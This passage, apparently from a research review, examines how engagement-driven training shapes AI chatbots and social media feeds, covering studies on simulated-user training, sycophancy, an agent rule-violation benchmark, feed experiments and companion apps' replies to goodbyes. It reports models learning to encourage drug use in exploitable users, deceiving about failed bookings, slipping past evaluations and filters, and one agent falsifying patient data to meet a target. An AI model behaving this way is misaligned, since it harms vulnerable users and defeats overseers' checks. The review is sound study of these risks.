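Training proceeded in rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated the conversations, and the researchers selected those with the best and worst ratings. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then made replies like those in the best conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst less likely, and the updated model started the next round. KTO suits data from a live product because it needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, not a choice between two.

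Before training, the model gave almost no harmful replies, apart from some in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. A simulated chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model told him a small hit was a great idea.

This result is less surprising given that the simulated users in the therapy setting were designed to approve of encouragement. It still wasn't guaranteed, because the method finds new behaviour only through random variation in the model's replies, and the best-rated behaviour went directly against the model's safety training.

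Most real people who talk to a chatbot about an addiction would not reward it for encouraging the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of the therapy users were "gameable", meaning they gave positive feedback to harmful replies. The model also received a short memory of each user that hinted at the user's character. After training, it encouraged harm among the 2% and gave everyone else proper advice. In two test conversations, a user called Mateo confessed in the same words to losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The model praised his honesty and offered to help him find the causes when the memory described him as independent, but told him that his wife needed to be more submissive when it described him as gullible.

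A few users are enough to produce this behavior because pleasing them still raises the model's score. Suppose 98 of 100 users like replies that discourage drug use, 2 like replies that encourage it, and each user gives one point for a reply they like. A model that always discourages drug use earns 98 points, and one that always encourages it earns 2. A model that can tell the two groups apart and give each the replies it likes earns 100. Once the model has learned everything else, it can only gain the last two points by encouraging drug use in the two users this harms.

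The model needs some cue to tell gameable users from the rest. In follow-up experiments where half the users were gameable, arbitrary character traits seemed to be enough, as did slight differences in the opening message or in the user's behaviour one exchange later. In some of these experiments, the model had a little more trouble telling users apart. A product that remembers months of conversation would give the model much richer cues.

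Standard evaluations mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues gave the models one test of toxic language and two of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so is untruthful or against the user's interest. On one sycophancy test, where a higher score is worse, the original model scored 0.14. The model trained with only gameable therapy users scored 0.21, but the one trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13, slightly better than the original. The test questions contain no sign that the person asking is gameable, so a longer test of the same kind would not help. Reading conversations from the training setting would help more, but a reviewer who picked 100 at random would still have about a 13% chance of seeing no gameable user.

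Mixing ordinary safety data into every round, an obvious remedy, did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data. It did lower the score on the same sycophancy test to 0.06, less than half the original, so a company that relied on that test would have concluded that the remedy was working.

Using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better. This often reduced the harm, though none of the four versions that the researchers tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through and instead started to discourage people from booking. When a user who had mentioned a worry about subtitles wanted a weekend pass to a film festival, the model did not mention the booking error and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer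 first. This shift is expected when a filter catches open lies but misses subtler deception. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that passed.

Developers could not rely on the model's reasoning to detect manipulation either. Williams and colleagues gave the models a hidden space to reason in before replying, and found some text consistent with deliberate manipulation. Self-justification was more striking, with the reasoning distorted to support whatever the training had rewarded.

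### A company that trained on conversation length

Two years earlier, Chai Research had published a similar experiment on its own customers, who use its app to talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) described how the company turned its users' behaviour into a reward. The chatbot was GPT-J, a now outdated model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made its replies bland.

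Paying people to judge replies was slow and expensive, so Irvine and colleagues labelled replies by what users did. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging only if the user answered it. A stricter version required two further messages. Under either rule, a goodnight that ended the conversation would count as unengaging. Another scheme marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one. The company also tried star ratings, but 84% of them gave the full four stars, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

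The reward model was a small language model that learned to predict these labels from the conversation so far. In the live app, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies at each turn, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest.

This left the chatbot itself unchanged, so it could write only what it could have written before, but selection alone can change what users see. Suppose one in twenty of the chatbot's replies to a goodnight is a plea, and the reward model always scores pleas highest. With four candidates, about 19% of users who say goodnight would get a plea, and with sixteen, about 56% would. Irvine and colleagues found that sixteen candidates led to longer conversations than four, but they kept to four because of the cost and delay.

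The reward model for continued conversation, trained on 12 million labelled examples, lengthened the average conversation by 51% compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. The abstract gives a figure of up to 70%, but the highest result in the text is 54%, which also involved a different version of the chatbot. The paper has an X in place of some numbers, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

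The most interesting test lasted 30 days and assigned each group of new users to one of three reward models or to none. The table shows the change for each reward model relative to the group without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
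| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users had still been active without a reward model, the increase in the last row would bring that to about 13%. The reward model that increased conversation length the most improved retention the least. This gives some support to the argument that a company that plans for the long term will behave better than one that counts messages. Asking for a different reply is a sign of dissatisfaction, and a company that wanted people to come back benefited from taking those requests into account.

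Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked and whether they came back. They did not measure whether those people were better off or how often the chosen replies were manipulative, and they did not compare the results with any promise the company had made. The experiment is good evidence that a company raised real users' engagement by training a reward model on that engagement, but it is no evidence that the company broke a promise.

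The method also derives its reward from private conversations. Chai published the data used for the labels, an anonymised collection of 50 million partial conversations, to encourage others to build engaging chatbots.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025) measured both gains and harms in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. In the prompts, they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, each with a biography, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character chose between two versions of the text.

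El and Zou trained the models in two ways. One method fine-tuned the model on whichever version the majority preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the characters' comments on both versions. Models trained with text feedback won slightly more often on average, and the table gives their results. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harm | Before | After |
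|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | | Populism | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| | | Populism | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.9% |
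| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, even though the models were still instructed to be truthful. Most of the absolute changes were small. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation cited in the abstract amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. For elections, the abstract combines the Llama model's gain in votes with the Qwen model's rise in harm, so the table is more reliable.

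The measures of harm are rough too. GPT-4o labelled a text as disinformation if it added any number not in the source. This rule counted a post that changed "at least 78" deaths to 80 but excluded false claims without numbers. Populist language is a debatable harm, since a candidate might well want it. In sales, three runs of the labelling on the untrained Llama model's pitches gave 1.8%, 2.5% and 2.5%, so a rise to 2.6% could easily be noise.

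El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Win rates rose again, as did populism and misrepresentation. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Training for approval therefore seems to cause some loss of accuracy fairly often, but the kind of inaccuracy depends on what the audience likes.

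They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini itself through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks, which are closer to what most companies would want to do.

### Warmth and agreement

A company may also train its chatbot to be friendly, hoping that people will enjoy talking to it. This can have side effects similar to those of rewarding engagement directly. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) collected 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. The training did not use ratings, message counts or return visits.

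The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions with checkable answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%. The range in the abstract is 10 to 30 points, well above these average increases. The gap between the models grew to about 11 points when users stated a false belief and about 12 when they said they were sad. These figures come from the 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a later version in 2026.

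Fine-tuning alone probably did not cause the extra errors. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, with one exception, so a company that ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. The experiment did not test whether people use warm chatbots more. If they do, an A/B test will favour the warm version, and the company will launch a model that makes more errors.

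Sycophancy might also come from the people who compare replies during training. If they generally prefer agreement, a chatbot that learns from their choices will learn to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three public collections of human choices. The researchers work or worked at Meta, which has an interest in the result. They used a language model to grade how much each reply validated the user and whether the user's claim warranted the validation.

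In many pairs the two replies were equally agreeable. Where they differed, people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right. The collections differed most on invalid moral claims. The more validating reply had an advantage of 23 percentage points on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, but a disadvantage of 2 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries to capture a range of values. People's preferences therefore don't always teach chatbots to flatter, and a developer can reduce the problem by choosing carefully who does the judging and what they judge.

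Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that training can amplify a weak signal from an automated judge, though they did not train a model on these choices and so could not show how much sycophancy a 59% preference would produce. They asked a language model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on 20 sets of these rules, and trained it separately on rules that favoured the opposite of each value. The rates of inappropriate agreement differed by 0.3 percentage points on average after 10 steps of training, and by 3 points (39.9% and 36.9%) after 1,000 steps.

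The effect is modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately picked values that were likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions. Even so, a company that rewards support and empathy to keep a promise about well-being can, if it writes the rules badly, reward the chatbot for telling people what they want to hear.

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions from invented users, each preceded by a one-paragraph profile of the user. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from almost nothing for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the user had little effect. This suggests that the information companies store about users, partly to make their products feel more personal, can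 also make a promise of honesty harder to keep.

### Agents with a target and a rule

Instructions alone can make a performance target conflict with a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with computer tools. Each scenario gives the agent a performance target and legal, ethical or safety rules. Some also contain a loophole, such as a check that confirms a safety log exists but does not examine its contents.

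In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. It may not disclose health information without consent, and it may invite only eligible patients. The task requires at least 50 invitations a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file are eligible. The other 25 have a test result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10.0. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, treated these results as probable data entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote all 25. By falsifying the data, it broke the eligibility rule but not the privacy rule.

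A later revision of the benchmark tested 12 models, most of them recent. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, while GPT-5.5 committed violations in 21% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 44% and Grok 4.20 in 63%. Each scenario came in two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only made clear how much depended on it. Without the demand, Grok's rate fell from 69% to 56%, but GPT-5.5's rose from 17.5% to 25%. Compared with older models from the same product families, the violation rate had risen in four families and fallen in five.

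Both versions contain a target, so comparing them cannot show how often an agent would break the rules without one. Few of the 40 scenarios resemble a social media feed or a companion chatbot, since 19 concern healthcare and only four concern social media and content moderation. Li and colleagues also warn against reading the results as rates of misconduct in real use. A company can conclude that writing a rule and a target into the same prompt does not ensure that the agent will follow the rule when the two conflict. The result for Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that an agent can follow the rules under this kind of pressure, at least in these scenarios.

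### From simulated users to real products

Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, because a language model playing a diner never arrives at the restaurant to find that there is no table. A real customer who did might leave a bad rating or delete the app. El and Zou accept that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts, which might prevent some of the harm they found.

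This objection is strongest where people discover the deception quickly and the company traces their anger to the reply that caused it. If a model falsely claims to have booked a restaurant, any thumbs-up probably comes before the user finds out there is no reservation. Training on that rating will reward the lie unless the company also collects the later complaint and uses it.

Williams and colleagues also answer that their simulated users do not have to be typical. If one real user in fifty rewards harmful replies, a model may learn to identify that user. The disagreement is then about how reliably a model could do so from real feedback, which is much messier than the simulated feedback. Most people never click thumbs up or down, and someone with an addiction may welcome honest advice one day and resent it the next.

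El and Zou also asked real people to choose between sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate predicted using simulated customers. But only 38 people made those choices, and El and Zou analysed the choices as independent, so the result is less certain than its statistics suggest. The experiment also measured only persuasion. Participants may have preferred the trained model's pitches for their style, and might have marked a pitch down if they had spotted a false claim in it. Williams and colleagues cite a separate study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human annotators in lower-stakes settings.

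Simulation can also understate the danger, because a simulated user can't form a habit or lose touch with friends. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten exchanges, but the training became too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two. Their results therefore cover replies that are rewarded almost immediately, not dependence that builds up over months.

A perfect simulation would still not show how a particular company trained its product, because approval ratings, a warm style, badly written grading rules and a stored user profile can all produce the same flattering reply. Williams and colleagues point out that press reports had shown a Chai chatbot encouraging a vulnerable person to do serious harm, and that its messages resembled those of their own trained models. They suggest that the company's engagement training could have been responsible. That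 suspicion is reasonable, but GPT-J's training on novels or the design of the character could also have been responsible. Deciding between these explanations would require the company's records of which model and reward were in use at the time, and a comparison of the replies with and without that reward. Chai at least published its method, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues note that the exact training practices for most commercial chatbots remain opaque.

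## Field experiments on recommender feeds

Researchers have better evidence about real users of feeds than of chatbots, partly because they can compare a ranked feed with a chronological one. A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows, so the comparison shows what the ranking adds. Researchers can then ask whether a feed that ranks for engagement gives people what they say they want. Companies often take a rise in use as a sign that it does.

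### What Twitter's users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American users of Twitter (now X) for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, judging the author's emotions, reporting their own, and saying whether they wanted to see similar tweets.

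The table shows how tweets in the ranked feed differed from those in the chronological feed. Differences are given in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much ratings vary from tweet to tweet. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would put the average tweet in the ranked feed above about 68% of those in the chronological feed.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
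|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political choices were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement ranking does not simply ignore users' wishes. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed, so at least for political tweets, the feed that kept people longer was not the one they preferred. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test for retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back. Readers did report more happiness,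 but they also reported more of every other emotion the survey covered.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on users' answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest of the twenty or so that each person had rated. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but it was also more one-sided. Most of the drop in partisan material came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents, and most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet instead of choosing at random, hostility fell sharply, without the extra exposure to the reader's own side.

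Nobody used the simulated feed, and it could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. A platform with thousands of candidate posts might find civil posts from the other political side that users would welcome.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to identify the values in the posts available to them. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30). Among those posts, the ones the algorithm was more likely to promote tended to express values that people ranked lower (correlation −0.15). This mismatch was much larger for Democrats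 than for Republicans, and in a replication the posts the algorithm favored slightly matched Republicans' values. Replies may explain part of the gap between what people want and what the algorithm shows them.

People's likes and reposts agreed fairly well with their values, but their replies did not, possibly because people often reply in order to argue. X's formula at the time weighted replies far more heavily than likes, so arguing with a post could have led the system to show a user more posts to argue with. Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test. Their data on it are also limited, with 961 usable likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies.

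### Switching the ranking off

Switching off engagement ranking is one possible remedy if it promotes angry posts. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. Working with Meta, they moved consenting users to chronological feeds. Over the next three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review based on public evidence and a workshop with people from seven platforms.

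The chronological feed had mixed effects. Facebook users saw less uncivil material, but users on both Facebook and Instagram saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The share from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The experiment found no significant change in polarisation and little change in political attitudes.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that Meta's ordinary feed combined engagement predictions with terms that lowered the score of poor-quality posts. The chronological feed removed both, so the comparison cannot separate their effects or show that ranking for engagement protects people from bad sources. A company could keep the quality terms while giving engagement less weight, but neither group in this experiment had such a feed.

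The lack of an effect on attitudes can also be interpreted in more than one way. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

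Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on their views. The accounts people followed may explain this difference. By the end, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The chronological feed still shows posts from followed accounts, so turning off the algorithm after years of use leaves some of its influence in place. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in ways that Gauthier and colleagues could not measure. The political direction of the effect was also observed on only one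 platform during one summer.

Neither switch had a significant effect on users' own reports of their well-being. That is less reassuring than it sounds. For people who switched the algorithm on, the estimate was 0.03 SD towards lower well-being, and its p-value implies a margin of error that runs from a very small improvement to a decline of about 0.1 SD. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes like this by less than 0.05 SD. By the same formula used earlier for A/B tests, detecting a change of 0.05 SD takes

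7.85 × 2 / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

users in each group, or somewhat fewer if the researchers also know how each person answered beforehand. This is more than the whole of Gauthier and colleagues' sample.

### Use that people try to limit

Economists often distrust surveys, because people can tell a researcher they would rather read less about politics without having to act on it. Another way to find out what people want is to see whether they will restrict themselves. Someone who already uses an app exactly as much as she wants has little reason to limit tomorrow's use, because the limit could only stop her from doing something she might choose to do. If she sets a limit and her use falls, she probably expected to use the app more than she wanted to.

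Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, built an estimate on this reasoning and published the final version in the *American Economic Review* in 2022. The experiment took place in 2020 and, as Allcott and colleagues describe it in a later policy brief, included roughly 2,000 American adults. It had two interventions:

- The researchers paid people for a time to use social media less. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming.
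- They let people set limits on their own future screen time. This reduced use substantially, which suggests that people have trouble with self-control.

Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model to these responses. It assumes that using the apps today increases the desire to use them later, and that people sometimes give in to temptations they would rather resist. They estimated that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. Habit contributes to this figure because each lapse makes the next one more likely. The experiment also suggested that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems, so some people who could benefit from a limit may not set one.

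The estimate that 31% of use comes from failures of self-control depends on the model as well as the data, and a different model of temptation would produce a different number. It also does not isolate the effect of ranking, since a chronological feed or a chat with friends can be hard to put down too. But it does give a rough measure of the gap between a user's impulsive and considered selves in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theory. If the estimate is roughly right, a company that counts minutes is including many that its users would have preferred to spend elsewhere.

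### Changing what the ranking rewards

A company can replace its existing feed algorithm with a different one rather than remove it altogether. Several researchers have tried alternatives on live platforms, without the companies' help, by writing browser extensions that rearrange the feed before the user sees it.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that used a language model to find posts on X expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties. For ten days, a browser extension showed some of the 1,256 participants more of these posts and others fewer. Greater exposure immediately made people sadder and angrier. The experiment also changed affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own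 party and the other one, by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Milli and colleagues, who had found that users often did not want to see such hostile posts, report that moving them down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

A later experiment ran for six months rather than ten days. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 people to an unchanged feed or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. Two alternatives moved up posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. A fourth added posts that challenged political stereotypes, and a fifth added news from a range of credible sources. The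 table gives the average effect of all five.

| Outcome | Average change |
|---|---|
| Gap in warmth between the parties | −1.5 degrees |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Users' reports of their experience | −0.038 SD |

Four of the five alternative rankings appeared to increase time spent on X, and their results also pointed towards less polarisation. The increase is the most interesting result for a company that believes any change to its ranking must reduce engagement. X's ranking evidently did not maximise time spent on the platform, at least on desktop computers, where the extension worked. On Facebook, most of the alternatives reduced use somewhat.

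On average, the changes made people's experience of the feeds slightly worse. Adding news produced one of the two clearest reductions in polarisation but also the largest fall in reported experience (0.068 SD). The version that moved kind posts up and hostile ones down reduced polarisation by almost as much without significantly worsening the experience, so it is probably the most promising of the five. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being from the five versions together. The changes that benefit public life may therefore differ from those that users enjoy, and both may differ from those that raise engagement.

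These effects are small, and the evidence for them has gaps. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although those who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who remained. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their reading, and this probably weakened the effects. It also makes time spent harder to interpret, because someone who leaves Facebook on a laptop may open it on a phone. If a platform changed its feed for everyone, people might write different posts, an effect that no experiment on scattered individuals can measure.

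### Effects that change over time

If long-run profit protects users, an unpopular feature should raise use at first and lower it later. Facebook reported something close to this with notifications in a data science post on the company's blog, *Analytics at Meta* (2023). In an experiment, it sent some users only a few notifications, which at first appeared to make them more satisfied but reduce their use of the app. The team suspected that satisfaction would eventually bring people back, so it kept the experiment going for a year. Use gradually recovered, and by the end people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more.

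Cunningham and colleagues collected two similar cases. In the table, the Facebook case runs in the opposite direction, because the company took protections away.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowers the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months and rose above the comparison group's |
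| Facebook removes some quality terms, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users | Activity up on most measures after a month, with impressions up about 0.4% | Activity lower after two years |

According to the review, the experiments that inform a launch typically run for one or two weeks. A company that looked only at engagement during such a test would probably have kept the notifications and the trashy videos, and might have dropped the rules against clickbait. Each choice would have reduced engagement in the long run. Better measurement would have helped users here even if the company cared only about engagement.

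Three cases cannot show how often this happens, especially as companies have more reason to publicise results in which treating users well also benefited the company. Not every reported effect reversed. Platforms at the workshop reported that users with chronological feeds still spent less time and returned less often after months or years. Twitter began such an experiment in 2016, and a later analysis found that the chronological group saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. Someone who values a feed that is easy to put down may consider this a success, but a company gains no engagement by offering it.

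The reversals also involve annoyances that users can recognise, such as interruptions and misleading headlines, so they say little about slow or hidden harms.

### Asking users instead of watching them

Companies can avoid waiting a year by asking people about individual posts. A platform asks a small random sample of users, for example, whether a post was worth their time. It then trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered and adds that prediction to the feed's score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used such surveys.

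Some evidence suggests that adding predicted user feedback to feed ranking improves what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In a 2022 analysis, the company used clicks on the small X that hides a post to predict what people would dislike. Ranking with this signal improved "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

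The predictions are weak, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Clicks and viewing time are far more plentiful than answers, which partly explains why they still dominate. People also give most posts a 4 or 5 out of 5. Their answers depend on the wording, and asking whether a post is good for the world can get a different response from asking whether the user likes it. A company can therefore choose, perhaps innocently, the question whose answers best fit its other goals.

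Companies will more readily adopt survey signals if those signals also help retention. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Some of them worked at platforms, and readers cannot check what participants said at a private workshop. The claim is plausible, but it has much less support than the finding that engagement ranking increases use.

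Feed settings also give information about what users want, but on most platforms only a few per cent of users use them. According to a Meta document from a court case, cited in the review, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A company can therefore truthfully tell parents or legislators that it offers a control while having good reason to expect that almost nobody will use it.

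### From welfare to broken promises

Feed experiments mostly measure what people saw, how they felt and how long they stayed. They seldom test whether the company kept a dated promise, so they provide little evidence for the four-part test's claim that the product broke a stated commitment. A feed can make someone angry without breaking any published rule, and it could break a privacy promise even if every rating of its posts improved.

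Facebook's 2018 ranking change is a partial exception, because Zuckerberg had announced that it would serve people's well-being, though this was an aim and not a definite commitment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. This suggests that the company missed its aim, though the survey could have failed to detect a small benefit or harm.

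The experiments are more useful for judging whether a breach raised engagement, and they show that the answer may depend on when engagement is measured. Suppose Facebook had promised to limit clickbait and then removed the quality terms for everyone. The experiment on those terms suggests that the breach would have raised activity after a month and lowered it after two years. The company's motive would depend on what its managers knew when they made the change. If they had seen only the first month's figures and launched because of them, they would have put engagement ahead of the promise, even though the change later reduced engagement.

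## Audits of chatbots and trials with their users

Chatbots have no chronological setting to serve as a comparison, so outside researchers mostly study them through audits or randomized trials. In an audit, they send similar messages to deployed products many times and record the replies. In a trial, they randomly assign people to different chatbots, or to different versions of one, and measure the effects on those people. Researchers can use an audit to find out whether an app sends pleading replies to users who say goodnight, but they need a trial to find out whether those replies keep users awake. Trials usually use a chatbot the researchers built themselves, so they provide little evidence of how often real products send such replies.

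### How companion apps answer a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues, combines both designs. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching old conversations for 60 common phrases such as "gtg" and "ttyl". About 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, contained at least one, as did about 12% in two collections of conversations with newer AI companions. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye. Unlike closing the window, a goodbye gives the app warning that the user is about to leave.

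De Freitas and colleagues audited six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then sent a standard farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, starting a new account or conversation each time, and two of them sorted the replies by hand. The abstract describes 1,200 real farewells, but the farewells came from GPT-4o and only the chatbots' replies were real.

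| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share | Carried adverts | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | No | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish. With Flourish, it would be about 31%.

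The coders identified six tactics. The most common, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies pleaded, demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. In about 13%, the character tried to restrain the user, for instance by grabbing their arm, and in 3% it carried on as if the user had said nothing. Some replies used more than one tactic.

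This definition of manipulation is broad enough to include "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say and mean little by it. The simulated user, played by GPT-4o, also made that reply more likely. The researchers had told it to ask follow-up questions and keep the conversation going, and it then left abruptly after four exchanges. A narrower definition would produce lower figures, but it would still include pleading with the user to stay and grabbing the user's arm.

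Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them. It gave no manipulative replies in 200, so its true rate under these conditions is probably below about 1.5%. De Freitas and colleagues had expected this result and took it as support for the idea that an app's purpose shapes its behaviour. But Flourish differs from the other apps in being a wellness app, being owned by a public benefit corporation (a company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as profit), and having nothing extra to sell. Any of these differences could explain the result, as could its underlying model or its developers' instructions. Replika also offers a single supportive companion instead of a large cast of characters, so that design is evidently not enough to prevent manipulative replies.

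### What the replies do to people

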